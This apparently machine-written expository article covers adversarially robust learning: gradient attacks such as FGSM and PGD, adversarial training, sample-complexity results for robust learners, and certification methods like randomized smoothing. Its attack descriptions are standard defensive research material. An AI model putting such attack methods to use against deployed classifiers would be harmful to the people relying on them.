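# Robustness guarantees against attackers that were not used in training

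## What an attacker is and what a robustness guarantee can promise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer on it. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, trace the wide interest in the problem to work on image classifiers from 2013 onwards. Researchers have since found adversarial examples in voice recognition, reinforcement learning and, as jailbreak prompts, language models. The defence with the best practical record is probably adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers on the altered inputs. But whoever attacks the released model may use a different method, and then it is not obvious how much the training protects the model. That depends on what the developer wants to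 guarantee and against which attackers.

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, classified it as a gibbon (described in a caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

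Goodfellow and his colleagues' explanation is mostly arithmetic. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$, then moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score changes by 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.03. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for tiny coordinated changes to add up in the same way.

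### Predictors, perturbation sets and attackers

A predictor $h$ assigns a label to every input. Most of the theory uses two labels, −1 and +1, and assumes that each input $x$ arrives with its correct label $y$ from a distribution $D$ that the developer does not know. The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains the altered inputs that an attacker may submit in place of $x$. For images the usual choice is

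$$U(x)=\{z : \|z-x\|_\infty \le r\},$$

which means every image in which no single value differs from the original by more than $r$. This is partly a convenience. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, point out that the sets people really care about are "natural" or imperceptible changes, and that developers use simpler ones partly because they have to specify the set explicitly for training.

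An attacker $A$ is a procedure that takes a predictor $h$ and a labelled input and returns one element of the perturbation set $U(x)$. Because it receives $h$, it can adapt its output to that predictor. Two attackers with the same perturbation set may differ greatly in effectiveness, since one may search for hours while another returns $x$ unchanged. A perfect attack oracle returns an element of $U(x)$ that $h$ misclassifies whenever one exists, and otherwise certifies that none exists. An imperfect attacker may miss such an element when one exists, and practical attacks on neural networks are imperfect.

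All of these attackers act on inputs after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes them from adversaries who corrupt the training data, against whom adversarial training may not help at all. The term "training attacker" therefore refers to an attack the developer runs during training, not to data poisoning.

Two numbers describe how a predictor fares. The attack error is the probability that one given attacker makes it err:

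$$\mathrm{err}_A(h;D)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(A(h,(x,y)))\neq y\big].$$

If the attacker makes random choices, the probability runs over those too. The robust risk is the probability that a bad perturbation exists at all:

$$R_U(h;D)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some } z\in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq y\big].$$

This second formula does not include an attacker, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could find $z$ in a reasonable time or with any current method. Montasser (2023) notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that if $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

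Threshold predictors on a line illustrate the difference. The predictor $h_a$ labels a number +1 if it is at least $a$, and −1 otherwise. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label changes from −1 to +1 at 0.5, and an attacker may move an input by at most 0.05. The predictor $h_{0.5}$ makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its robust risk is 10% because an attacker can move any input between 0.45 and 0.55 across the threshold. An attacker that always adds 0.05 succeeds only on inputs between 0.45 and 0.5, so its attack error is 5%.

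### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

The two standard attacks on neural networks both use the gradient of the loss. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is a number that grows as the network with parameters $\theta$ gives less weight to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to $x$ gives, for each input value, the direction in which the loss increases. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

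$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This attack produced the panda example. For a linear model, no other perturbation within the allowed range causes more error, so FGSM's attack error equals the robust risk. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on FGSM examples, with $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

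In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and one large step can miss perturbations that several small ones would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore repeats the step and corrects the course each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{U(x)}$ moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For the image set above, it clips each value. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, may change by up to 8, and moves in steps of 2. If the attack starts it at 103 and the gradient keeps its sign, the pixel goes to 105, 107, and then 109, which the projection clips to 108, and it stays at 108. The attack usually starts from a random point of $U(x)$, and a thorough attacker restarts it several times and keeps the best result.

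The choice of attack strongly affects the measured error. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its error was 12.7% on unaltered images, 43.9% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 54.2% under PGD with 20 steps. The three attacks were run on the same network with the same perturbation set, and differed only in how they searched that set. Each figure is a lower bound on the share of test images that have some successful perturbation, so the true share could be higher.

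Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training procedure, as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training inputs.
2. Run the attack on each of them against the network as it stands.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the original labels.
4. Draw the next batch and attack the changed network afresh.

The fresh attack in each round matters because perturbations that beat yesterday's parameters may be harmless to today's. Variants differ in what they feed to step 3. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean and altered inputs, half and half, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on the altered ones alone. The latter write the aim of the loop as an optimisation problem in two layers:

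$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}L(\theta,z,y)\Big].$$

The attack works on the inner maximum, and the parameter update works on the outer minimum. A value close to zero would mean that almost all inputs have no successful perturbation, whatever method an attacker used to search for one. But the attack only approximates the inner maximum, so a low loss on the perturbations it found does not guarantee this. Step 3 also has a smaller gap. Danskin's theorem justifies computing the parameter update at the worst perturbation, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds here and rely on observing that the loss falls in practice.

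Theorists replace the loop by an idealised procedure, the robust empirical risk minimiser. Given a class $H$ of predictors and $m$ training examples, it returns

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1\big[\text{some } z\in U(x_i)\text{ has }h(z)\ne y_i\big],$$

that is, a predictor with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training as a heuristic for this computation. The heuristic part is easy to forget when a theorem about the minimiser is applied to a network trained with PGD.

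The loop can work well against the attack it trains on. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, FGSM training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the gain came from the attack and not from variety in the data. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large perturbations, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. They showed no robustness to PGD, even though both attacks use gradients and stay within the same perturbation set.

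### Three promises

A developer who has a finished predictor $h$ might promise that its attack error is small for one named attacker. This promise covers only that attacker, and training can make it true without lowering the robust risk. In the threshold example, suppose the developer trains against the attacker that always adds 0.05. Moving the threshold to 0.55 reduces that attacker's success rate from 5% to zero, because inputs below 0.5 now land below the threshold and the rest land on or above it. An attacker that always subtracts 0.05 then succeeds on every input from 0.5 up to 0.6, so its success rate rises from 5% to 10%. The robust risk is still 10%, and the predictor now also misclassifies 5% of unaltered inputs.

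A more ambitious promise covers a family $F$ of attackers that share some restriction. The most common family is the first-order attacks, which use only values of the loss and its gradients with respect to the input. It includes FGSM, PGD and many procedures that nobody has written yet. The promise must specify whether the attacker uses one member of the family on every input or can choose whichever member works for each input. Choosing for each input gives the attacker more power, and a developer who ignores this will report too low an error rate under attack.

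The strongest guarantee is a small robust risk. Because robust risk covers the entire perturbation set, the guarantee holds against every attacker limited to that set, even one with unlimited time.

These quantities form a chain:

$$\max_{A\in F}\mathrm{err}_A(h)\ \le\ \Pr\big[\text{some }A\in F\text{ makes }h\text{ err on }(x,y)\big]\ \le\ R_U(h).$$

The left inequality holds because whenever a particular attack in the family succeeds on an input, at least one attack in the family succeeds on it. The right inequality holds because every attack returns an element of $U(x)$, so a successful attack returns a misclassified one.

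Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 100 images. Attack A fools the predictor on 10 images and attack B on 12, with 4 images in common. The largest attack error is 12%, but an attacker who can choose between A and B for each image has a combined success rate of 18%, since 10 + 12 − 4 = 18. The robust risk on these images is therefore at least 18%. The data give no upper limit, because the tester knows only that these two attacks failed on the other 82 images. If a report gives the 10% and 12% without the overlap, the combined success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 22%. The CIFAR-10 figures above also omit the overlap, and an attack with a lower overall success rate than PGD may well succeed on images where PGD fails.

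A proven upper bound on the robust risk also bounds every quantity to its left in the chain. A successful attack raises the lower bound on every quantity to its right, but an unsuccessful attack gives no new bound on the robust risk.

The inequalities can also become equalities. "Run A, check whether it worked, and if not run B" is itself an attacker, with an attack error of 18% in the example. If a family contains all such combinations of its members, committing to one attacker does not lower the attack error, at least when the family is finite. If the family contains a perfect attacker, all three quantities are equal. A promise about a family is therefore a separate promise only to the extent that the restriction on the family prevents its members from finding perturbations that exist. How far the first-order restriction does this for neural networks is both an empirical and a mathematical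 question.

### Learning with high probability

So far $h$ was given, but a learner has to produce it from a finite sample, which may be unrepresentative. The usual way to handle this is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which uses two tolerances. The error $\varepsilon$ is the share of future inputs on which the predictor may fail. The failure probability $\delta$ is the chance that an unrepresentative training sample leads to a predictor that fails on more than this share. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, at most one training sample in a hundred, on average, leads to a predictor with a robust risk above 5%. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution $D$, so the developer need not know $D$, but training and future examples must be drawn independently from the same $D$.

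In the realizable case some predictor in the class $H$ has zero robust risk, and the learner must reach

$$R_U(\hat h;D)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

In the agnostic case no such predictor need exist, and the learner only has to come close to the best one in the class:

$$R_U(\hat h;D)\le\inf_{h\in H}R_U(h;D)+\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

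Anyone judging a guarantee should check whether it is agnostic or realizable. In the threshold example with evenly spread inputs, every threshold has a robust risk of at least 10%, so an agnostic guarantee with $\varepsilon=0.02$ only bounds the robust risk at 12%. If no inputs fell between 0.45 and 0.55, the threshold at 0.5 would have zero robust risk, and the bound with the same $\varepsilon$ would be 2%. The realizable assumption is strong for real images because it requires the class to contain a predictor that is right on every allowed perturbation of practically every image.

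A learner is proper if it always returns a member of $H$, and improper if it may return something else, such as a majority vote of several members. The distinction is rarely necessary in ordinary learning, but it is essential in robust learning.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also state the PAC definition for a single attacker, replacing $R_U$ with $\mathrm{err}_A$. The robust risk $R_U$ uses the same fixed set of perturbations for every predictor, whereas an attacker responds to the predictor, so each candidate $h$ is evaluated on different altered inputs. Montasser and colleagues remark that a guarantee for one attacker is therefore not immediate. They count both the training examples needed, called the sample complexity, and the learner's calls to the attack, called the oracle complexity.

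### Three measures of a class of predictors

Both quantities depend on how rich the class $H$ is, and the bounds in this field use three different dimensions to measure it. The thresholds show how much these dimensions can differ.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single number either label, but they cannot label two numbers $p<q$ as +1 and −1 respectively, because any threshold that labels $p$ positive also labels $q$ positive. Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1, although there are infinitely many of them. The VC dimension governs how many examples ordinary learning needs, and the same now holds for robust learning with a known perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, in the realizable case, on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples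 suffice for any class of VC dimension $d$.

The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the largest number of predictors one can choose so that every pattern of answers occurs for some input. For two thresholds $a<b$, no input lies below $a$ and at or above $b$, so the pattern in which $h_a$ answers −1 and $h_b$ answers +1 never occurs, and the dual dimension of thresholds is also 1. For other classes, the dual dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. A class of VC dimension $d$ has dual dimension at most $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $d=10$, and some classes attain this bound. For many natural classes, such as linear predictors, the two dimensions are equal or nearly so. The dual dimension matters mainly for learners that combine many predictors by a vote, because it limits how many votes they need.

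The Littlestone dimension applies to a different setting, in which examples arrive one at a time in the worst possible order. An opponent picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces the correct label. At least one predictor in the class must agree with all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force the best learner to make. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with inputs at its nodes and labels on its branches, in which every path from the root agrees with some predictor in the class.

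With $n$ thresholds, the opponent can force mistakes by bisection. In each round, it picks an input that splits the remaining thresholds in half and declares the learner's prediction wrong, which leaves half of the thresholds. It can force $\log_2 n$ mistakes, rounded down, so three with eight thresholds and 19 with a million. A learner that always predicts with the majority of the remaining thresholds never makes more. For the class of all thresholds on the real line, the opponent can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, while the VC dimension is still 1.

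Even when the training data are random, a learner that finds out about the perturbation set only through attacks receives examples in an order chosen by an opponent. The attacker sees the current predictor and returns a point that the predictor gets wrong, much as the opponent does in the bisection game. This is why Montasser and colleagues could prove that a class is robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle alone, whatever the perturbation set, only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. On a computer the dimension is always finite, and for thresholds stored as 32-bit numbers it is at most 32, but it can still be large for richer classes with many parameters.

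### The question left open in 2021

Montasser and colleagues gave guarantees for two extremes. A learner with a perfect attack oracle can bound the robust risk, which protects against every attacker for that perturbation set. A learner that can call one imperfect attacker can bound that attacker's attack error, provided the attacker does not change over time. They stated that this second guarantee is of a different kind, because a stronger attacker may succeed far more often against the same predictor. Practice lies between these extremes, because nobody has a perfect oracle for a large neural network or can count on meeting only the attack used in training.

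Their paper therefore closes with two questions. When does robustness learned from a training attacker $A_{\mathrm{train}}$ carry over to a different test-time attacker $A_{\mathrm{test}}$? And what forms of access during training are necessary and sufficient to guarantee robustness against a whole family of attackers, such as the first-order ones?

Without any condition, the answer to the first question is no, as the example of the two attackers on the line shows. A useful answer must name a relation between $A_{\mathrm{train}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{test}}$, or a property of the perturbation set or the predictors, that excludes such cases and that a developer could plausibly check. Mądry and colleagues conjectured one such relation in 2017, that PGD can stand in for every first-order attack, and supported it with experiments but not a proof. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial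 inputs, still warns that the protection from adversarial training may weaken when the test-time attack differs from the training attack.

To show that a given kind of access to a family of attacks is sufficient, we need a learner that succeeds with it. The access might be calls to a few members of the family, or to an attack that is nearly as good as any of them. Showing that the access is also necessary requires a proof that no learner could succeed with less. For first-order attacks, the developer cannot train against a complete list, because the family is infinite and its future members are unknown.

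## Guaranteeing robustness when the perturbation set is known

If a developer can write down the perturbation set $U(x)$ and knows that future attackers will stay inside it, a proven bound on the robust risk covers all of them, whatever method they use. The bound also holds whichever attack the developer trained against, because it applies to the finished predictor.

Such a bound comes from either a learning theorem or a certificate. A learning theorem guarantees, before training starts, that a certain procedure will probably return a predictor with a small robust risk. A certificate proves, for one input at a time, that no allowed perturbation changes a trained network's answer.

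### Why one robust minimiser can fail

In ordinary learning, it is enough to return any predictor in the class that fits the training sample, if the sample is large compared with the VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the robust counterpart of this rule, robust empirical risk minimisation, can fail even when the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a predictor with zero robust risk.

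A small version of their construction shows why. Take 300 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every predictor in the class labels all 300 inputs +1, but 100 of them are weak, meaning that the predictor labels one point in each of their perturbation sets −1. The class has one predictor for every possible choice of 100 weak inputs, and no two predictors share a −1 point. The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If one predictor labels both points −1, no other predictor labels either of them −1.

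Now suppose that +1 is the correct label everywhere and that the data are drawn uniformly from the 200 inputs that are not weak for one predictor $h^*$, so that $h^*$ has zero robust risk. A learner with 100 examples has seen at most 100 of the inputs. At least 200 remain unseen, and the sample does not identify which of them are the 100 weak inputs of $h^*$, which never occur. Any predictor the learner returns from the class has 100 weak inputs, and for a randomly chosen $h^*$ at least 50 of them, on average, are among the 200 that occur. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 25%, although the minimiser makes no robust error on its sample.

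A larger sample would solve this particular problem, but for any given sample size, the same construction with more inputs causes the same failure. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all sample sizes into one class of VC dimension 1. For every sample size $m$ and every proper learner, there is then a distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This is possible because robust errors depend on whole perturbation sets, so their patterns can be far richer than the class's labelings of fixed points, which are all that the VC dimension measures.

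In the example, the predictor that always answers +1 has zero robust risk but is not in the class. A learner can still produce it by taking a majority vote among any three different members of the class, because no two members answer −1 at the same point. An attacker could fool any one of the three, but each requires a different perturbation, and the attacker can submit only one.

For some classes, the learner does not need to output a predictor from outside the class. For example, a majority vote of thresholds on a line is itself a threshold. More generally, Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper robust learner exists if, for every majority vote of class members, some member makes the same predictions, at least on the points where the majority is large enough.

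In 2019, Montasser and colleagues also gave an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension $d$ and every perturbation set. Its sample size grew with the product of $d$ and the dual VC dimension $d^*$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the sample size for ordinary learning depends on $d$ alone. With $d=10$ and $d^*=2{,}047$, the product is 20,470. Two papers removed the factor of $d^*$ in August and September 2026.

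### Bagging robust minimisers

Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, means training the same learner on many random resamples of the data and letting the results vote. Montasser applies it to the robust minimiser, with $n$ training examples:

1. Choose the number of voters $N$, of order $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$.
2. For each voter, pick a random number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, and keep only the first $t$ examples.
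3. Draw $t$ examples from these with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
4. Run the robust minimiser on the resample and store the predictor it returns.
5. Return the majority vote of the $N$ stored predictors.

In the realizable case, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the vote satisfies

$$R_U(\hat h;D)\le C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the perturbation set. The sets may be infinite.

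An attacker facing a single minimiser can choose a perturbation after seeing the predictor, but to defeat a majority vote, one perturbation must fool at least half of the voters. The proof considers, for each input $x$, the perturbation that fools the largest share of all the minimisers that random training samples could produce. This perturbation does not depend on any particular sample, so replacing every $x$ by it gives an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$. Each minimiser also fits its own sample perfectly in this problem, because it is correct on every perturbation of its training examples. Ordinary theory then shows that only a share of order $d/n$ of inputs have a perturbation that fools half the minimisers. The random cut-off in step 2 turns this statement about averages into one that holds with high probability.

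The method can need many voters, since $d^*$ can be exponential in $d$. Montasser proves that no learner can avoid this in general. For every $d$ there is a collection of classes, each with VC dimension $d$ and $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$, that defeats any learner limited to $d^*-1$ calls to the minimiser. On some class in the collection, the learner has a robust risk above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. With $d=10$, 2,046 calls can be too few, whereas a vote of three minimisers is enough in ordinary learning.

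In the proof of the lower bound, the predictors returned to the learner probably do not include the one with zero robust risk, however the learner chooses its calls. If there are fewer than $d^*$ of them, there are two points, one labelled +1 by the target and the other −1, that no returned predictor distinguishes. The attacker submits the first point when the correct label is +1 and the second when it is −1. The learner has almost no information about which point is which, so it errs about half the time on such inputs, however it combines the returned predictors. The argument assumes that the learner knows the class only through the minimiser's answers, so a learner with other access to the class might need fewer calls.

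For neural networks, each call would be a full run of adversarial training. Most developers could not carry out thousands of runs, even though the runs can be done in parallel. The 2019 method needed on the order of $n^d$ calls and a boosting procedure whose rounds must run one after another. The new bound also reduces the number of queries needed when a learner can explore $U$ only through a perfect attack oracle. It also removes a reason, based on sample size, for comparing the learner only with predictors that are robust on a larger set than the attacker's.

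### A counting proof and the optimal rates

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same realizable rate with a different resampling scheme and a shorter proof. In what they call binomial bagging, each voter trains on a subset that includes each example with probability 1/2. The exact version runs the robust minimiser on all $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ examples, which is infeasible for realistic sample sizes, but a random selection of subsets approximates it well.

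Take $m$ examples on which some predictor in the class makes no robust error. For each example $i$, leave it out, form the vote from all subsets of the others, and check whether any perturbation of $x_i$ makes this vote wrong. Let $q$ be the number of examples with such a perturbation, and let $z_i$ be one for example $i$. The claim is that $q\le 60d$, however large $m$ is.

1. Exactly half of all subsets omit example $i$. Since their vote is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of their minimisers are wrong there, which makes at least a quarter of all subsets. On average, then, a subset's minimiser errs on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ points. It follows that at least one subset in 16 has a minimiser that errs on $q/5$ points or more.
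2. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of right and wrong answers on $q$ points when $q\ge d$ (this is Sauer's lemma). So a single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must come from at least $2^m/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ subsets.
3. A robust minimiser is correct on every perturbation of every example in its own subset. If it errs at $z_i$, its subset cannot contain example $i$. All the subsets behind the pattern therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do that.

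Steps 2 and 3 are compatible only if

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$, while the right side grows polynomially. For $d=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails, and it fails for every larger $q$. The same calculation works for other values of $d$.

A left-out example is distributed like a new one, so the expected robust risk of a vote trained on $m-1$ examples is at most $60d/m$, which is 1% for $d=10$ and $m=60{,}000$. The proof doesn't depend on the number of elements in $U(x)$ or on how $z_i$ was found, so the bound is the same whether each example has one alternative input or infinitely many.

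To get a guarantee with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train votes on initial stretches of the sample of different lengths and then take a vote among those. Their general result also covers the agnostic case. If $R^*$ is the smallest robust risk in the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_U(\hat h;D)\le R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

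When $R^*=0$, only the last term remains, as in the realizable bound above. In general, on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice. A simple majority vote is too crude for the agnostic case, so the learner uses held-out data to set the share of votes a label needs. Montasser's agnostic bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor in the sample size.

Both rates are optimal up to constants. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, robust learning is ordinary learning, and no ordinary learner can beat these rates in the worst case. So in the worst case over distributions, robustness to a known set requires at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. For a particular distribution, the increase can be larger. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result of Schmidt and others for data drawn from two overlapping Gaussian distributions. Ordinary learning needs a constant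 number of examples there, while robust learning needs a number that grows almost as fast as the square root of the input dimension.

These results do not yet give a useful error bound for a large neural network. The VC dimension of a network usually grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so a network with millions of parameters trained on 50,000 images gets a bound above 100%. The other obstacle is computational, because step 3 of the counting proof needs a minimiser that is correct on every perturbation of its training examples. A network trained with PGD may be wrong on a perturbation that PGD missed, even for an image in its own training set. A network trained on a subset containing example $i$ can then still make an error at $z_i$, so the count no longer limits $q$. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness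 in practice.

### Certificates and randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof that, for a given input $x$, the network gives the same answer on all of $U(x)$. It avoids both obstacles because it applies to the finished network, however the developer trained it. Researchers usually report the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that receive both the correct label and a certificate. If the certified accuracy is 60%, the robust risk on those test inputs is at most 40%.

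Exact verification methods decide for each input whether a harmful perturbation exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that nobody had scaled these methods to networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods scale further but sometimes fail to certify a safe input. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a weak network or a weak proof method.

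Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and his colleagues analysed, works for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It replaces the original classifier $f$ by a smoothed one, which returns the answer that $f$ gives most often when someone adds random noise to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each input value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose there are two classes, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and $f$ classifies 90% of the noisy copies of $x$ as A. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. A robustness guarantee needs a bound on how far this shift can lower the share classified as A.

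We know nothing about $f$ except the 90%, so we have to assume the worst arrangement of the other 10%. Moving the cloud raises the probability of points that lie far out in the direction of $\delta$, and raises it more the further out they lie. The most harmful $f$ therefore answers B exactly on the outermost 10% in that direction and A everywhere else. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) The boundary between the two answers is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the move, the boundary is closer to the centre of the cloud by the length of $\delta$. If $p_A$ is the original share of A answers, the new share is at least

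$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The smoothed classifier still answers A as long as this exceeds one half, that is, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

In the example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the answers, and one of length 0.64 could reduce A's share to 50%. With more than two classes, $R$ becomes $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_B$ is the probability of the second most probable class.

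Length here is the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one value by the full range, or 100 values by about 25 steps each on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Guaranteeing a larger radius than $R$ requires knowing more about $f$, because for every perturbation longer than $R$, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier with the same noise probabilities whose smoothed answer changes.

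Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and his colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the network classifies 90% of the 100,000 copies as A, using this bound instead of 90% reduces the radius in the example only from 0.64 to about 0.63. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying an image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The number of copies also limits the radius, which is just under $4\sigma$ even if the network classifies all 100,000 as A.

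The certificate applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. The deployed system estimates that vote from perhaps 100 copies and abstains when the result is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can make the system abstain often by pushing the vote towards a tie, although the system will rarely give a wrong answer. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on the application.

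### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Other certificates use the structure of the network and involve no sampling. Interval bound propagation computes a range that must contain each value in the network, one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$. If the layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have midpoints $W\mu+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$. An increasing activation function maps the ends of each range to the ends of the next. The method certifies the input if, at the last layer, the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score has a positive lower bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) computes the bounds on these differences directly.

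The ranges are always valid but often much too wide, because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. For example, if two units each copy an input value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the difference is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate across layers, so developers usually train the network to keep its ranges narrow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes interval propagation as central to all recent leading methods for this kind of certified training.

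A third approach builds the network to limit how quickly its scores can change with the input. If the difference between any two scores changes by at most $L$ per unit of perturbation, and the top score leads by a margin $M$, no perturbation smaller than $M/L$ can change the answer. The smallest such $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. This certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network, whereas smoothing needs many thousands. But limiting $L$ restricts what the network can learn, and the main criticism of the approach has been its poor accuracy on large datasets.

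### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

On ImageNet, Cohen and his colleagues certified 49% of test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 in 2019, with an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images. At radius 3, they certified 12%. They tested 500 images, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the share certified at radius 0.5 to 56% by adding adversarial training. The training attack was imperfect, but this did not weaken the guarantees, because certification does not rely on the attack.

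More recent smoothing methods often put a denoiser in front of the classifier, typically a diffusion model of the kind used to generate images. They also try to avoid a trade-off in choosing the noise level $\sigma$. Little noise gives good accuracy at small radii but cannot certify large ones, while heavy noise can certify large radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to choose the noise level for each input. This is valid only if the chosen level stays constant around the input, so the method smooths and certifies the second model too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On CIFAR-10, the reported relative improvements over earlier methods with adaptive noise are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On ImageNet, the reported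 gains are 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.

Lipschitz networks have also improved, though they started with lower certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network, has 37.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet for an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With models of around a billion parameters, LipNeXt improves on prior work by 3% at that radius and by 8% at radius 1. In 2019, smoothing had already certified more images than BRONet at over three times the radius, but its certificates have a small probability of error and require much more computation per image.

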